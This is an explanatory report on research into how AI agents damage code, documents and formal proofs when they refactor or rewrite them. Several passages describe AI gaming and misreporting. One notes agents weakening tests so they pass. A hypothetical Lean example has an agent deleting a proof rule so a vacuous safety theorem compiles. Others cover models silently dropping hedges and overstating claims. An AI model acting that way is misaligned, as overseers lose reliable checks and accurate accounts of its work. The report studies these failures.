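Tian and colleagues then took patches that had not resolved their issue and had a language model judge each unrequested refactoring in them and remove or repair any it considered unnecessary or unsafe. The share of patches that compiled rose from about 19% to 38%, but only 2.8% went on to pass all the tests, so most of the patches had other faults besides the extra refactoring.

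A vague request can also lead an agent to restructure code that doesn't need it. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) gave agents 60 Java programs that were already clean. A simulated user asked for further refactoring ten times in a row, without saying what to change or why. The five models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 turns.

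Fifty of the programs were short solutions to standard problems, 13 to 229 lines long. On these, each model's edits before it first declined to change anything totalled 8 to 31 times the length of the original, depending on the model. Most of the improvement in measured quality came in the first round. GPT-5.4 added and later removed an average of 13 elements, such as methods, per program. Claude Opus 4.8 stopped earliest, after about three rounds on average, but it resumed when the user asked again and made more changes after stopping than any other model.

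The simulated user was designed to be unreasonable, and most real users would have stopped asking. Jiang and colleagues also measured only the amount of rewriting and the code's quality, not whether the programs still behaved the same. Even so, a developer can't assume that code still needs work just because an agent will keep editing it. Unnecessary edits increase *N* in the calculation of surviving errors and bring no benefit.

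### Badly tangled code

The code that most needs refactoring is often the hardest to refactor safely. *From Cosmetic to Structural* (Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg, 2026) tested this on 24,620 programming-contest programs written in C++, Java and Python. A small open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refactored each program twice, once without outside tools and once with access to a commercial tool that lists design flaws and scores code from 1 to 10. In the run with the tool, the model was instructed to continue while the tool still reported flaws. Borg works for CodeScene, which makes the tool.

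Without the tool, the model mainly renamed variables. With it, the model split long functions into shorter ones far more often, and the programs passed their tests less often. The pass rate fell from 77.2% to 68.6% in Java, from 82.4% to 78.7% in Python and from 62.1% to 59.8% in C++. The C++ result is a poor guide to the effect of restructuring because its failures include 575 runs that lost the connection to the tool.

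The kind of failure changed too. In Java, the share of programs that compiled and ran but gave wrong answers rose from 12.6% without the tool to 19.1% with it, and it also rose in the other two languages. These failures cause no compiler error or crash, so someone has to compare the program's output with the right answer. They became more common even though the model changed fewer lines with the tool. In Java, the median was 103 lines with it and 139 without. A short diff that moves logic between functions can be riskier than a long one that renames variables.

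For code in reasonable condition, the restructuring was usually worth the risk. Across all programs, the share that both passed the tests and received a better score rose by 21 to 26 percentage points. For badly tangled programs, the risk outweighed the benefit because the model broke them more often. This happened below a score of 4.9 in C++, 5.9 in Java and 7.1 in Python. These thresholds are rough because few programs scored below 6, and another model or tool would probably give different ones.

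The model also had no access to the tests, and its instructions didn't ask it to check that the program still worked. In most of the seven logs the researchers read, it finished without compiling or running anything. A developer who lets an agent run a good test suite should expect far fewer failures. But old, tangled programs often have no such suite, and Hagatulah and colleagues suggest that people or more cautious tools may need to improve the worst files before agents work on them.

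### Results in the agents' favour

Agents do much better at refactoring when someone has already decided what change to make. *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) selected 100 large refactorings that developers had made in 87 open-source projects. Each task came in two versions, one with a detailed description of the change (about 1,900 characters) and one that named only an area to improve (about 40 characters). The score combined the project's own tests with automatic checks that the old code patterns were gone and the new ones were in place.

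The best score was 69.6% with the detailed description and 7.9% without it. Agents scored badly if they broke the program, but also if they made a different but sensible improvement or a very small one, so the 7.9% doesn't show how often they broke programs. Asking agents for several proposals and picking the one closest to the developers' choice raised the best score without the description to 20.6%. These agents were therefore much better at carrying out a refactoring than at choosing one. Even a detailed description doesn't guarantee success, since agents also failed tasks in SWE-Bench ProMax, which had precise descriptions.

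Meta has used agents for refactoring at a much larger scale, in a system called RACER. It searches the company's code for problems such as unused or overly complicated functions, writes a change, compiles and tests it, and sends it to an engineer for review. Mockus, Banga and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, report in *Autonomous Refactoring for Perfective Maintenance at Scale* (2026) that 35% of the changes that RACER started and engineers accepted needed no human edits. Engineers spent 4% as much time on these as on an ordinary change, 34% as much on changes they had to correct, and 76% as much on comparable clean-up work done by hand.

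Mockus and colleagues also measured how long engineers later spent on changes to the refactored files. The time fell at least as much after RACER's refactoring as after refactoring by people. This is encouraging, because code that an agent had damaged or made harder to follow should have taken longer to work on. But the researchers acknowledge that RACER may have picked easier files, and they followed the files for only two months. They give no count of regressions, and the 35% leaves out the changes that reviewers rejected. The result applies to agents working with tests and human review, which is also how most companies would want to use them.

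Hagatulah and colleagues cite an earlier study of 567 pull requests by Claude Code, which found that 45.1% of the accepted ones had needed human revisions. At Meta, the corresponding share was 65%. Both figures show how often the code still needed human work, but they aren't error rates, because reviewers also ask for style changes.

### How often people broke code before AI

People also make errors when they refactor. Research from before coding agents is now mainly of historical interest, but it is the only long record of what happens when people refactor. According to the review by Tian and colleagues, Bavota and colleagues found that new defects often accompanied certain types of refactoring, especially those that rearrange how classes inherit from one another. Di Penta and colleagues found that bug fixes often followed refactorings. Bagheri and Hegedüs found refactoring in a large share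 of the commits that introduced bugs.

These results are hard to turn into a rate because developers often refactor while doing other work. When a commit contains both a refactoring and a new bug, the other work may have caused the bug. Herbold and colleagues found that only about half of the code in bug-fixing commits contributed directly to the fix. Agents also mix refactoring with other work, as might be expected, since they learned from code with this history.

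Older studies suggest that refactoring by people can make a program more reliable or worsen its design, depending on who does it and why. Horikawa and colleagues describe a study by Kim and colleagues at Microsoft, in which a dedicated effort to refactor parts of Windows 7 led to fewer defects after release. They also cite Cedrim and colleagues, who found that fewer than 10% of refactorings removed a known design flaw and more than 30% introduced a new one.

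None of these studies gives a human error rate that can be fairly compared with an agent's. Ferdous and colleagues came closest, finding breaking-change rates of 6.72% and 4.36% in refactoring, but the two groups were not doing the same tasks. A fair test would give developers and agents the same refactorings and run the same thorough tests on both results.

### Why the rates cannot be averaged

Four of the studies give something that looks like a failure rate for refactoring.

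| Study | What counts as a failure | Rate | Models or agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferdous and colleagues | A patch changes an interface | 6.72% | Five coding agents |
| Waseem and colleagues | A rewritten file lacks a function that another file calls | 7.3% | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and three others |
| Hagatulah and colleagues | A program fails to compile, run or pass its tests (without the tool) | 18 to 38% | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
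| Shi and colleagues | A project fails at least one test after a large refactoring | 58.8% | GPT-5.2, the best of six |

Much of the spread comes from whether a study measures mistakes per file or per task. If an agent has a 7% chance of making a mistake in each file, and mistakes in different files are independent, a task with 11.5 files has a 57% chance of containing at least one. This is close to 58.8% only by coincidence, since the studies count different mistakes, but rates of 7% per file and nearly 60% per task can both be right.

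Test coverage affects the rates too. A test suite that covers little of a program will pass many faulty refactorings, so agents can appear better on a project with poor tests. An agent that can edit the tests may also weaken them so that they pass. Waseem and colleagues found usable tests for 395 of their results, but the outcome was inconclusive for 330 of those. The 60 passes out of 65 therefore cover only the files that happened to have working tests.

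Results also vary with the programming language and the software that connects a model to the code. In SWE-Bench ProMax, GPT-5.2 solved 21.8% of the tasks with a minimal set of tools and 41.2% with a fuller one. With the fuller set, it solved 75% of the C tasks and 19.2% of the Java tasks. The other studies mostly cover Java and Python, because the programs that detect refactorings and breaking changes work best for those languages. As a result, much less is known about other languages.

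Results also differ between model generations, so measurements quickly go out of date. Thillen and colleagues note that GPT-5.1 Codex solved 75% of SWE-Refactor, another set of refactoring tasks, proposed only two months before the model's release. The newest models in any of these studies are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the studies tested Claude Fable 5, so the only evidence here about that model is its port of Bun, which got far more checking than most refactorings do.

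## What happens to documents and arguments when AI rewrites them?

A model can edit a document by replacing only the words that need to change, or by writing out the whole text again with the change included. Rewriting the whole text can damage any sentence, including those nobody asked the model to change, and no compiler or test suite will detect the damage.

*How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?* (2026) compares rewriting with local editing in terms of the tokens a model generates. To rewrite a document, a model generates all the unchanged text as well as the new text. For a local edit, it generates only the new text and a short copy of the old words, which software uses to find where the replacement goes. Correcting 20 tokens in a 5,000-token report therefore means generating about 5,000 tokens for a rewrite and about 40 for a local edit. Suppose a model miscopies one token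 in 100,000, a rate invented for this example. One rewrite would then have about a 5% chance of damaging the report, and a series of twenty would have about a 63% chance. With local edits, ordinary software copies the rest of the report without error.

*PatchWrite* (Yang, 2026) gives an example of such damage. A short article states that a model has 12 layers and, on another line, cites a paper that doesn't exist. A local edit and a rewrite of the whole text both repair the citation, but the rewrite also changes 12 layers to 16. Both versions produce a normal-looking PDF. Yang scripted this error, so the example shows what can go wrong but not how often it does.

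An agent can erase a co-author's work even when it copies text perfectly. *RevGuard* (2026) describes a case in which an agent reads a file to change a paper's title, and a co-author revises one section in the meantime. The agent then writes the whole file back from its earlier copy, overwriting the co-author's revision.

### A test on 52 kinds of document

Damage from one edit may be small, but people edit working documents many times. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how the damage builds up. The three Microsoft researchers created a benchmark, DELEGATE-52, with 310 work environments across 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography, music notation, recipes, fiction and Python code. Each environment contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten editing tasks, and some related files that the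 tasks don't need.

Checking so many edits by hand would have been very expensive, so Laban and colleagues used edits that a model can undo. One document is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit. The model splits the ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one ledger in date order in a new session. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so any difference in content is an error. Ten such round trips, with various tasks, make 20 interactions.

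A separate program for each domain compares the result's content with the original's. For recipes, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot. A score of 75% therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of the words are missing.

Writing the 52 scoring programs took a lot of work, but general-purpose measures did poorly at the same task. When GPT-5.4 rated how well pairs of documents matched, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the programs' scores on pairs of similar length. AI judges tended to rate damaged documents too highly because the documents still looked like the originals.

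All 19 models damaged the documents, with an average loss of about 50% after 20 interactions. The three best models lost about 25% on average: Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 80.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 73.1% and GPT-5.4 kept 71.5%. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a domain if it keeps at least 98%. Gemini 3.1 Pro met that threshold in 11 of the 52 domains.

Python was the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models reaching 98%. The models generally did somewhat better on repetitive, highly structured documents than on ordinary prose. One likely reason is that developers can check answers automatically when they train models on code, which is hard to do for prose. The Python result doesn't contradict the failure rates for refactoring, because DELEGATE-52 measures whether a file's content survives a round trip. A model can pass that test and still make a change that breaks another part of the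 program.

### Few errors, but large ones

Scores mostly fell in sudden drops. A document would come through some round trips almost intact and then lose 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. Drops of at least 10 points accounted for 80 to 98% of the total loss, depending on the model. By the end, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had at least one such drop, as did 50% of Claude Opus 4.6's and 55% of GPT-5.4's. Miscopying a token here and there would lower scores gradually, so it does not appear to be the main cause of the damage.

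Laban and colleagues also separated deletion, where content goes missing, from corruption, where content is still there but wrong. They did this by counting elements such as ledger entries. If a ledger with ten entries comes back with nine and scores 70%, the missing entry accounts for 10 points of the loss and corruption for the other 20. In general, with *c* as the share of entries still present and *s* as the score,

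deletion = 1 − *c*, and corruption = *c* − *s*.

Deletion made up 70 to 73% of the loss for two of the weakest models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22 to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The stronger models did less damage, but a larger share of it was corrupted content, which is easier to overlook. A deletion shortens the document, so even a word count may reveal it, but a corrupted document can have the right length and layout, and someone has to compare its content with the original to find the fault.

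GPT-5.4 damaged longer documents more. In a separate experiment, it kept 91.4% of documents of about 1,000 tokens after 20 interactions, but only 59.9% of documents of about 10,000 tokens, a length that many technical reports exceed. Removing irrelevant files raised its score in the main test from 71.5% to 77.8%.

Four OpenAI models did worse when Laban and colleagues let them read files, write files and run code. Their scores fell by about 6 points on average, and GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. An agent with tools can change one passage and leave the rest of the file alone, but these agents still regenerated much of the text. GPT-4.1 made 75% of its edits by writing out files and only 10% by running code. Even GPT-5.4 wrote out files slightly more often than it ran code, at 49% and 45%. This may explain the lower scores, along with the extra material the agents had to read.

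Many of the tasks gave the models little choice but to rework the whole document. Splitting a ledger by type of expense, for example, affects every entry, and the model has to understand each one to know where it belongs. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well an agent would correct one sentence with a good search-and-replace tool.

### How the losses compound

Gemini 3.1 Pro had kept 96.8% after one round trip (two interactions). If it had kept the same share of what remained on each trip, it would have had 0.968¹⁰, or about 72%, after ten round trips, but it had 80.9%. The same calculation also underestimates how much other models keep.

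| Model | Kept after 2 interactions | Constant rate predicts after 20 | Observed after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 55% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 41% | 48.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39% | 64.1% |

Averaging over easy and hard documents can produce this pattern even if no document gets any safer with time. Suppose that three quarters of the documents are easy and never lose anything, while the rest lose 12.8% of their remaining content on every round trip. The average after one round trip is

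0.75 + 0.25 × 0.872 = 0.968,

the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro's. After ten it is

0.75 + 0.25 × 0.872¹⁰ ≈ 0.81,

which is very close to the observed 80.9%. By then the hard documents have lost about three quarters of their content and have little left to lose, so the average falls more slowly. The same thing happens with any mixture of different loss rates.

The large failures fit this explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a large failure on the first round trip in 6.5% of runs. If the risk had been the same for every document on every round trip, 49% of runs would have had at least one large failure by the end, but only 38% did. Evidently, some documents were safer than others, or the risk fell in later rounds.

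The losses would probably have been greater with ten different tasks for every document. Most environments had fewer than ten, so later rounds repeated earlier tasks, which is easier for the models. When GPT-5.4 did and undid the same task ten times, it kept 87.1%, compared with 66.9% when it cycled through different tasks.

The average is a poor guide to what will happen to any one document. In the invented mixture it is 81%, but a hard document keeps about 25% and an easy one keeps everything. A trial of one or two edits is not much better. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after the first round trip but 16 points apart after the tenth. The damage continued after that, and GPT-5.4 was down to 58.7% by 100 interactions.

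### How far these results apply

Nobody looked at the documents between interactions, whereas a careful user would probably notice that half a ledger had disappeared and go back to the previous version. *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a later statement from the Microsoft research team, describes the benchmark as a stress test with simple tools. It adds that commercial systems can reduce the damage by checking results and using software made for particular kinds of document. That is plausible, but the statement gives no measurements from such a system.

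Other features of the test may make the models look better than they are. In about one in six of the steps that Laban and colleagues examined, the model carried out only part of the instruction, and a partial edit is easier to undo. The test also leaves out requests such as "improve the style", which have no exact reverse.

The newest model in the test, GPT-5.4, dates from March 2026. OpenAI's models had improved from 14.7% to 71.5% over the previous 16 months, so current models probably lose less. *AVCodeEdit* (2026) offers some evidence on later models, though for code that edits audio and video. GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash each made three successive edits to the same project. Of the checks on preserving source material that passed at the start, 88 to 92% still passed after the third edit. The scores aren't comparable with DELEGATE-52's, but these models also damaged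 things they had not been asked to change.

### When "roughly" becomes "exactly"

The programs in DELEGATE-52 work best on facts such as quantities, dates and entries. They are less suited to *meaning drift*, an unrequested change in what a text claims or how strongly it claims it. Changing one word can reverse an argument's conclusion, as in this invented example from an engineering report.

| | Original | After two edits |
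|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The seal starts to leak at roughly 80 °C. | The seal starts to leak at exactly 80 °C. |
| Conditions of use | The housing reaches 77 °C in normal use. | The housing reaches 77 °C in normal use. |
| Conclusion | The seal may leak in normal use, so the housing needs a heat shield. | The seal will not leak in normal use, so the housing needs no heat shield. |

Suppose a report says that a seal starts to leak at roughly 80 °C and concludes that it may leak at 77 °C. If the measurement was accurate to within 5 °C, the conclusion is right, because the leak could start at 75 °C. An edit meant to make the prose crisper then replaces "roughly" with "exactly". Now 77 °C appears to be safely below the limit, and the conclusion no longer follows. A second editor, asked to remove inconsistencies, changes the conclusion to say that the seal won't leak at 77 °C. The argument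 is now consistent, so a reader who sees only the new version has no reason to object. To find the error, somebody has to check the original wording or the test data.

*Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) tested whether AI reviewers notice this kind of change. Kaliutau altered the strength or precision of one claim in each of 80 short passages, for example by changing "some streams" to "all streams". In one version, the rest of the passage stayed the same. In the other, the model Gemma 4 31B reworded every sentence except the altered one. Four models then compared each version with the original and judged whether it preserved the meaning. None of the versions did, and the table shows how often the models wrongly said otherwise.

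| Reviewing model | Only the claim changed | Other sentences reworded too | Reworded, reviewer given a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

All four approved the altered claim far more often when the text around it had also changed. In one case DeepSeek V4 Flash described the change as a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift" and still approved the rewrite, so the problem wasn't always a failure to detect the change.

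The checklist required the reviewers to check each factual claim, qualification, negation, frequency, scope and cause, and to reject any change in certainty. It removed nearly all the errors except Gemma's. Kaliutau did not include any faithful paraphrases of whole passages, so nobody knows how many good rewrites the checklist would also reject. GLM 5.3 Flash, using the checklist, rejected 8 of 77 passages in which only a heading had changed.

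Kaliutau planted the changes himself, so his figures measure how well the reviewers work, not how often rewriting causes drift. But a check of 24 of Gemma's rewrites found possible unplanted changes of meaning in 20, even though Gemma had been told to keep every claim and qualification.

An overstated claim can also spread to people who never see the original. Kaliutau cites 2014 research on health news by Petroc Sumner and colleagues, which predates AI rewriting. When a university's press release overstated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories did so too, compared with 18% when the release was accurate.

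### How often models strengthen a claim

Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026), in *Paper Pilot*, tried to count drift directly. They gave GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 three cautiously worded paragraphs of research results and the data behind them, and asked the models to make each paragraph "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". A program then compared the versions and counted a revision as drifted if it added a number that the data didn't support, added a promotional word such as "dramatically", or removed a *hedge* (a word such as "may" or "suggests" that limits a claim).

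All 45 revisions drifted. Jha and colleagues repeated the test with instructions to tie every claim to the supplied evidence, and 19 of 30 revisions by GPT-4o mini (63%) and 9 of 15 by GPT-5.2 (60%) still drifted. The stricter instructions eliminated the promotional words, but some hedges still disappeared.

The newer model, GPT-5.2, was better only in that it added fewer promotional words. It added two in 15 ordinary revisions, while GPT-4o mini added 54 in 30. GPT-5.2 removed about 3.7 hedges per revision, slightly more than GPT-4o mini's 3.2. Under the stricter instructions, both removed about one or fewer per revision. A reader might easily notice added promotional words, but a missing "may" is harder to notice because the revised text shows no sign of the deletion.

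The 100% figure would be misleading as a general rate, because the request invited the models to promote the results and losing a single hedge counted as drift, even if the sentence expressed the same caution in other words. Jha and colleagues also invented the three paragraphs and call this part of their work preliminary. Their test shows that asking for more compelling prose reliably removes some caution, and that a prompt forbidding this only partly prevents it.

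*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more modest requests do less harm, using 86 student essays about self-driving cars written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised their drafts after an expert commented on them. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revised the same drafts with the same comments, under instructions ranging from improving the essay generally to correcting only the grammar.

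Even when told to make minimal edits, the models used 31 to 56% fewer pronouns and 40 to 87% more adjectives. When the students revised their own work, the share of any word class typically changed by less than 5%. To compare meanings, Abdulhai and colleagues also used a standard method that converts each essay into a list of numbers representing its content. By this measure, the models' revisions shifted the essays mostly in the same direction, and further than the students' revisions, which shifted them a little and in various directions.

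Such measurements respond to style as well as meaning, so they can't show how many essays ended up with a different argument. Individual examples show that some did. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and that America is not ready. It turned the student's reason against self-driving cars into a reason for them and dropped "perhaps".

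The expert's comments may explain some of the changes, since they dealt with content as well as wording and so conflicted with the instruction to fix only the grammar. But the models changed the emotional tone of the essays even more without the comments. All three models were small and cheap, and larger ones may follow a narrow request more closely.

If many researchers polish their papers with AI, hedging might decline across a whole field. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedging words in the abstracts of machine-learning papers fell 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, after language models came into wide use. The drop fits the experiments, but word counts can't show whether AI caused it or whether the bolder claims had better evidence.

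### Local edits and their limits

Editing in place prevents much of this damage, because the software leaves the other sentences unchanged. It also makes the remaining damage easier to find. If "exactly" is the only new word in a diff, a reviewer will probably ask where it came from, but in a full rewrite it is one of hundreds of new words.

The models do not always manage a local edit, though. After the scripted test, Yang had the model Qwen3.7-Plus repair 192 faulty articles by replacing a range of up to 40 lines. The system accepted 144 of the repairs. None of these introduced an unknown citation or an unsupported number, but about eight lost the unrelated line about the 12 layers. The other 48 attempts failed because the model tried to delete a line by replacing it with nothing, which the format did not allow. In normal use, the system would then have rewritten the whole section, something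 it was built to avoid. Adding one sentence to the prompt solved the deletion problem.

A more serious problem is that a correct edit in one place can leave other parts of the document wrong. If an engineer corrects the temperature at which the seal leaks in one section, the old figure may remain in the summary, a table and the conclusion. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors in India corrected AI-written answers to patients, either by editing the text themselves or by telling the AI what to change. One doctor complained that after he edited a sentence, the next one often repeated similar content, and said that these inconsistencies disappeared when the AI redid the answer. The researchers found informal phrasing and mistakes in grammar or punctuation in nine of the hand-edited answers and in none of those the AI reworked.

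Rewriting can also be better at making the requested change. *TimpaTeks* (2026) presents a method that selects which words to replace and leaves the rest unchanged. It preserved the original text well, but unrestricted rewriting was better when only the requested change mattered. *MemMend* (2026) compared local corrections with rewriting on the same 886 question-answering tasks. Local corrections scored only 0.8 points higher out of 100 for overlap with the right answer, and an AI judge found no clear difference. Those answers contained far less unrelated text that rewriting could damage than a long report does.

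In a long document, an editor can combine local edits with a search for everything that depends on the edited text. *LEDGER* (2026) describes a system that tracks these dependencies. When someone changes a figure's caption, for example, the system can find each paragraph that refers to the figure. The model can then edit those paragraphs one at a time and leave the others unchanged.

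## What can go wrong when a proof is rewritten?

A proof depends on its exact wording even more than an engineering report does. Long proofs use *lemmas*, intermediate results that each have a conclusion and hypotheses, the conditions under which the conclusion holds. Later steps use a lemma's conclusion, sometimes fifty pages on and without repeating its hypotheses, so an editor who changes a hypothesis has to find every step that needed the old one.

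### Two edits that break a theorem

In this invented example, two editors revise the textbook theorem that every continuous function *f* on a non-empty compact set *K* in *n*-dimensional real space, ℝⁿ, has a largest value. A set is *compact* if every sequence of points in it has a subsequence that converges to a point in the set. The proof takes a sequence of points in *K* along which *f* approaches its upper limit *M*. By compactness, a subsequence converges to some point *x* in *K*, and by continuity *f*(*x*) = *M*.

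| Version | Hypothesis | Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Original | *K* is a compact set in ℝⁿ | True |
| First edit | *K* is a closed and bounded set in ℝⁿ | True |
| Second edit | *K* is a closed and bounded set in a Hilbert space | False |

The first editor replaces "compact" with "closed and bounded", which students find easier. A closed set contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its points, and a bounded set fits inside some ball. By the Heine–Borel theorem, the two conditions are equivalent in ℝⁿ, so the edit is correct. A second editor then generalises the edited theorem to Hilbert spaces, which have lengths and angles like ℝⁿ but can have infinitely many dimensions.

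In infinitely many dimensions, the equivalence fails. The ball of radius 1 around the origin is closed and bounded, but it contains an orthonormal sequence e₁, e₂, e₃, …, whose members all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. By Pythagoras,

‖eᵢ − eⱼ‖² = ‖eᵢ‖² + ‖eⱼ‖² = 2,

so any two members lie √2 apart. The members of a convergent sequence eventually get arbitrarily close together, so no subsequence of this one converges, and the proof breaks at the extraction step.

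The theorem is now false too. Write xₙ for the coordinate of *x* in the direction eₙ, and let *f*(*x*) be the sum of (1 − 1/*n*)xₙ² over all *n*. Then *f*(eₙ) = 1 − 1/*n*, so *f* takes values arbitrarily close to 1 on the ball. But it never equals 1 there, because each term with xₙ ≠ 0 is smaller than xₙ², and these squares add up to at most 1.

Neither editor's diff shows the extraction step. If the first editor had kept "compact", the generalisation would have been correct, because the proof uses only compactness. A reviewer of the second edit would have to reread the unchanged proof and check whether each step still works in the new space.

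In October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a written proof. The company patched 14 other manuscripts the same day, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). None of the three withdrawn papers came with a computer-checked proof.

### What a proof checker verifies

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check them. Its main library, Mathlib, supplies standard definitions and theorems. A person or an AI model can construct a proof by any method, but a relatively small program called the *kernel* then checks every step against the rules of Lean's logic. The kernel would have caught the second edit above. After the first edit, the proof would have had to cite the Heine–Borel theorem, and Lean would have rejected that citation in a general Hilbert space.

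Lean keeps a theorem's statement separate from its proof, and later proofs rely only on the statement. If the statement and the definitions behind it stay fixed, an agent can replace the whole proof, and once the kernel accepts the new one, the theorem is as well established as before. Rewritten code has no such guarantee unless someone formally proves that the old and new programs are equivalent. Users may depend on anything a program does, and a test suite tries only a sample of inputs. A checked proof about all whole numbers covers every one of them.

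The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement someone intended. Once Lean accepts a proof, errors can still lie in the statement, its definitions, or any *axioms*, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof.

### Shortening and repairing formal proofs

AI-written formal proofs often need refactoring. Training rewards models for correct proofs but does little to discourage redundant steps or slow automatic methods, as *Lean Refactor* (2026) points out. Proofs also stop working when a new version of Lean or Mathlib changes something they use. *Lean Refactor* presents an agent that draws on a collection of refactoring strategies, and releases 9,000 of these along with more than 200,000 pairs of long and short proofs. The agent cut the computation needed to compile proofs by over 30%.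 Its versions of proofs from miniF2F, a set of competition problems, also worked in more of the later releases of Lean and Mathlib than the originals did.

*Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (Milikic, Đurić and Kunčak, 2026) describes a system that tries out replacements for parts of a proof. It keeps a replacement only if the new proof is shorter or takes less computation to check, and every required version of Lean accepts it. On the 60 problems of a refactoring competition, the search with the AI model scored 82.07 on average, and an automatic clean-up without AI raised this to 82.18. Lean accepted the final proofs in all 127 required combinations of proof and Lean version. A refactoring tool for code could also discard failed attempts, but only those that its tests detect.

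A revised proof can pass the kernel's check and still be harder to follow than the original. *Proof-Refactor* (2026) addresses this with an agent that turns fragments of a proof into general lemmas, proves the lemmas, and rebuilds the proof from them. On AI-generated proofs of problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition, this improved structure, reuse and readability compared with a strong baseline.

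### A safety theorem about no states at all

Rewriting a definition can do far more damage than rewriting a proof. Suppose engineers have proved that a lift never moves with its doors open. In this simplified Lean code, a `State` records the lift's floor, motion and doors, and `Next s t` means the controller can go from state `s` to state `t` in one step. An agent tidying the file has deleted one line.

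```diff
 inductive Reachable : State → Prop
-  | start : Reachable initial
   | step {s t : State} : Reachable s → Next s t → Reachable t

 theorem all_safe : ∀ s, Reachable s → Safe s   -- proof omitted
```

Under the old definition, the initial state is reachable, and so is any state that the controller can enter from a reachable one. Without the first rule, no state is reachable, because a state can become reachable only from another reachable state. "Every reachable state is safe" is then *vacuously true*, meaning that it holds only because there are no reachable states. Lean would accept a proof of it even for a controller that opens the doors between floors.

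Lean would probably report an error at first, because the old proof deals with a `start` rule that no longer exists. An agent told to make the file compile could delete that part of the proof. The shorter proof would then compile without errors, and the text of the theorem would be the same as before.

### How formal statements go wrong

Similar faults occur in the collections of formal problems that researchers use to test AI provers. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports contradictory hypotheses, which make a theorem vacuously true. One of its examples omits the requirement of finitely many dimensions, the same condition that the second editor removed from the theorem about largest values. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found 16 problems in miniF2F that nobody could prove as stated, some because of a missing bracket or the wrong library function. Other formal statements were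 easier than the original problems, which makes provers look better than they are.

Some errors come from Lean's conventions. Its natural numbers start at 0 and have no negatives, so 6 − 20 equals 0. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) used this to write a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number *n* above 2 is the sum of two primes *p* and *q*. In effect, he replaced *p* + *q* = *n* with *p* + *q* − *n* = 0. The two equations are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic, but in Lean's natural numbers the second also holds whenever *p* + *q* is less than *n*. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy it for every even number from 6 up. His proof of this version passed all six kernel checks, but of the 999,998 even numbers he tested, 3 + 3 gives the right sum only for 6.

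*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of open problems in Lean, lists other possible causes besides faulty translation: conventions that experts leave unstated, mistakes in the source text, and statements that changed as successive papers repeated them.

If an error makes a statement false, somebody will probably notice, because every attempt to prove it will fail. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles but is false, because it allows all three numbers to be 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will not accept a proof of it. An error that weakens a statement is more dangerous, because it makes the proof easier.

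A valid proof can also prove less than its author claims. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed degree-4 P = NP proof (UACD)* (2026) examined a claimed proof that P equals NP. The Lean code compiled and used no extra axioms, but its theorems did not imply that P equals NP. The proposed method combined at most four clues at a time, and on some puzzles with no solution it stopped without determining whether one existed.

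### Keeping the statement fixed

Lean users have several safeguards against such errors. The most direct is to freeze the statement before anyone works on the proof. Reservoir's *Comparator* describes a tool of the same name that starts from a challenge file, in which a trusted person has written the theorem and left the proof blank. The tool builds the challenge and the proposed solution in a sandbox and checks that every definition behind the theorem is the same in both. It then checks which axioms the solution uses and has Lean's kernel check the proof.

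Comparator would reject the edited lift file if the challenge had the old definition of `Reachable`, but it would find no difference if both files imported the edited definition. Freezing also fails if the challenge leaves a definition for the solver to fill in. A solver asked whether the Riemann hypothesis is true or false could define its answer as "the Riemann hypothesis" and prove that the two are equivalent.

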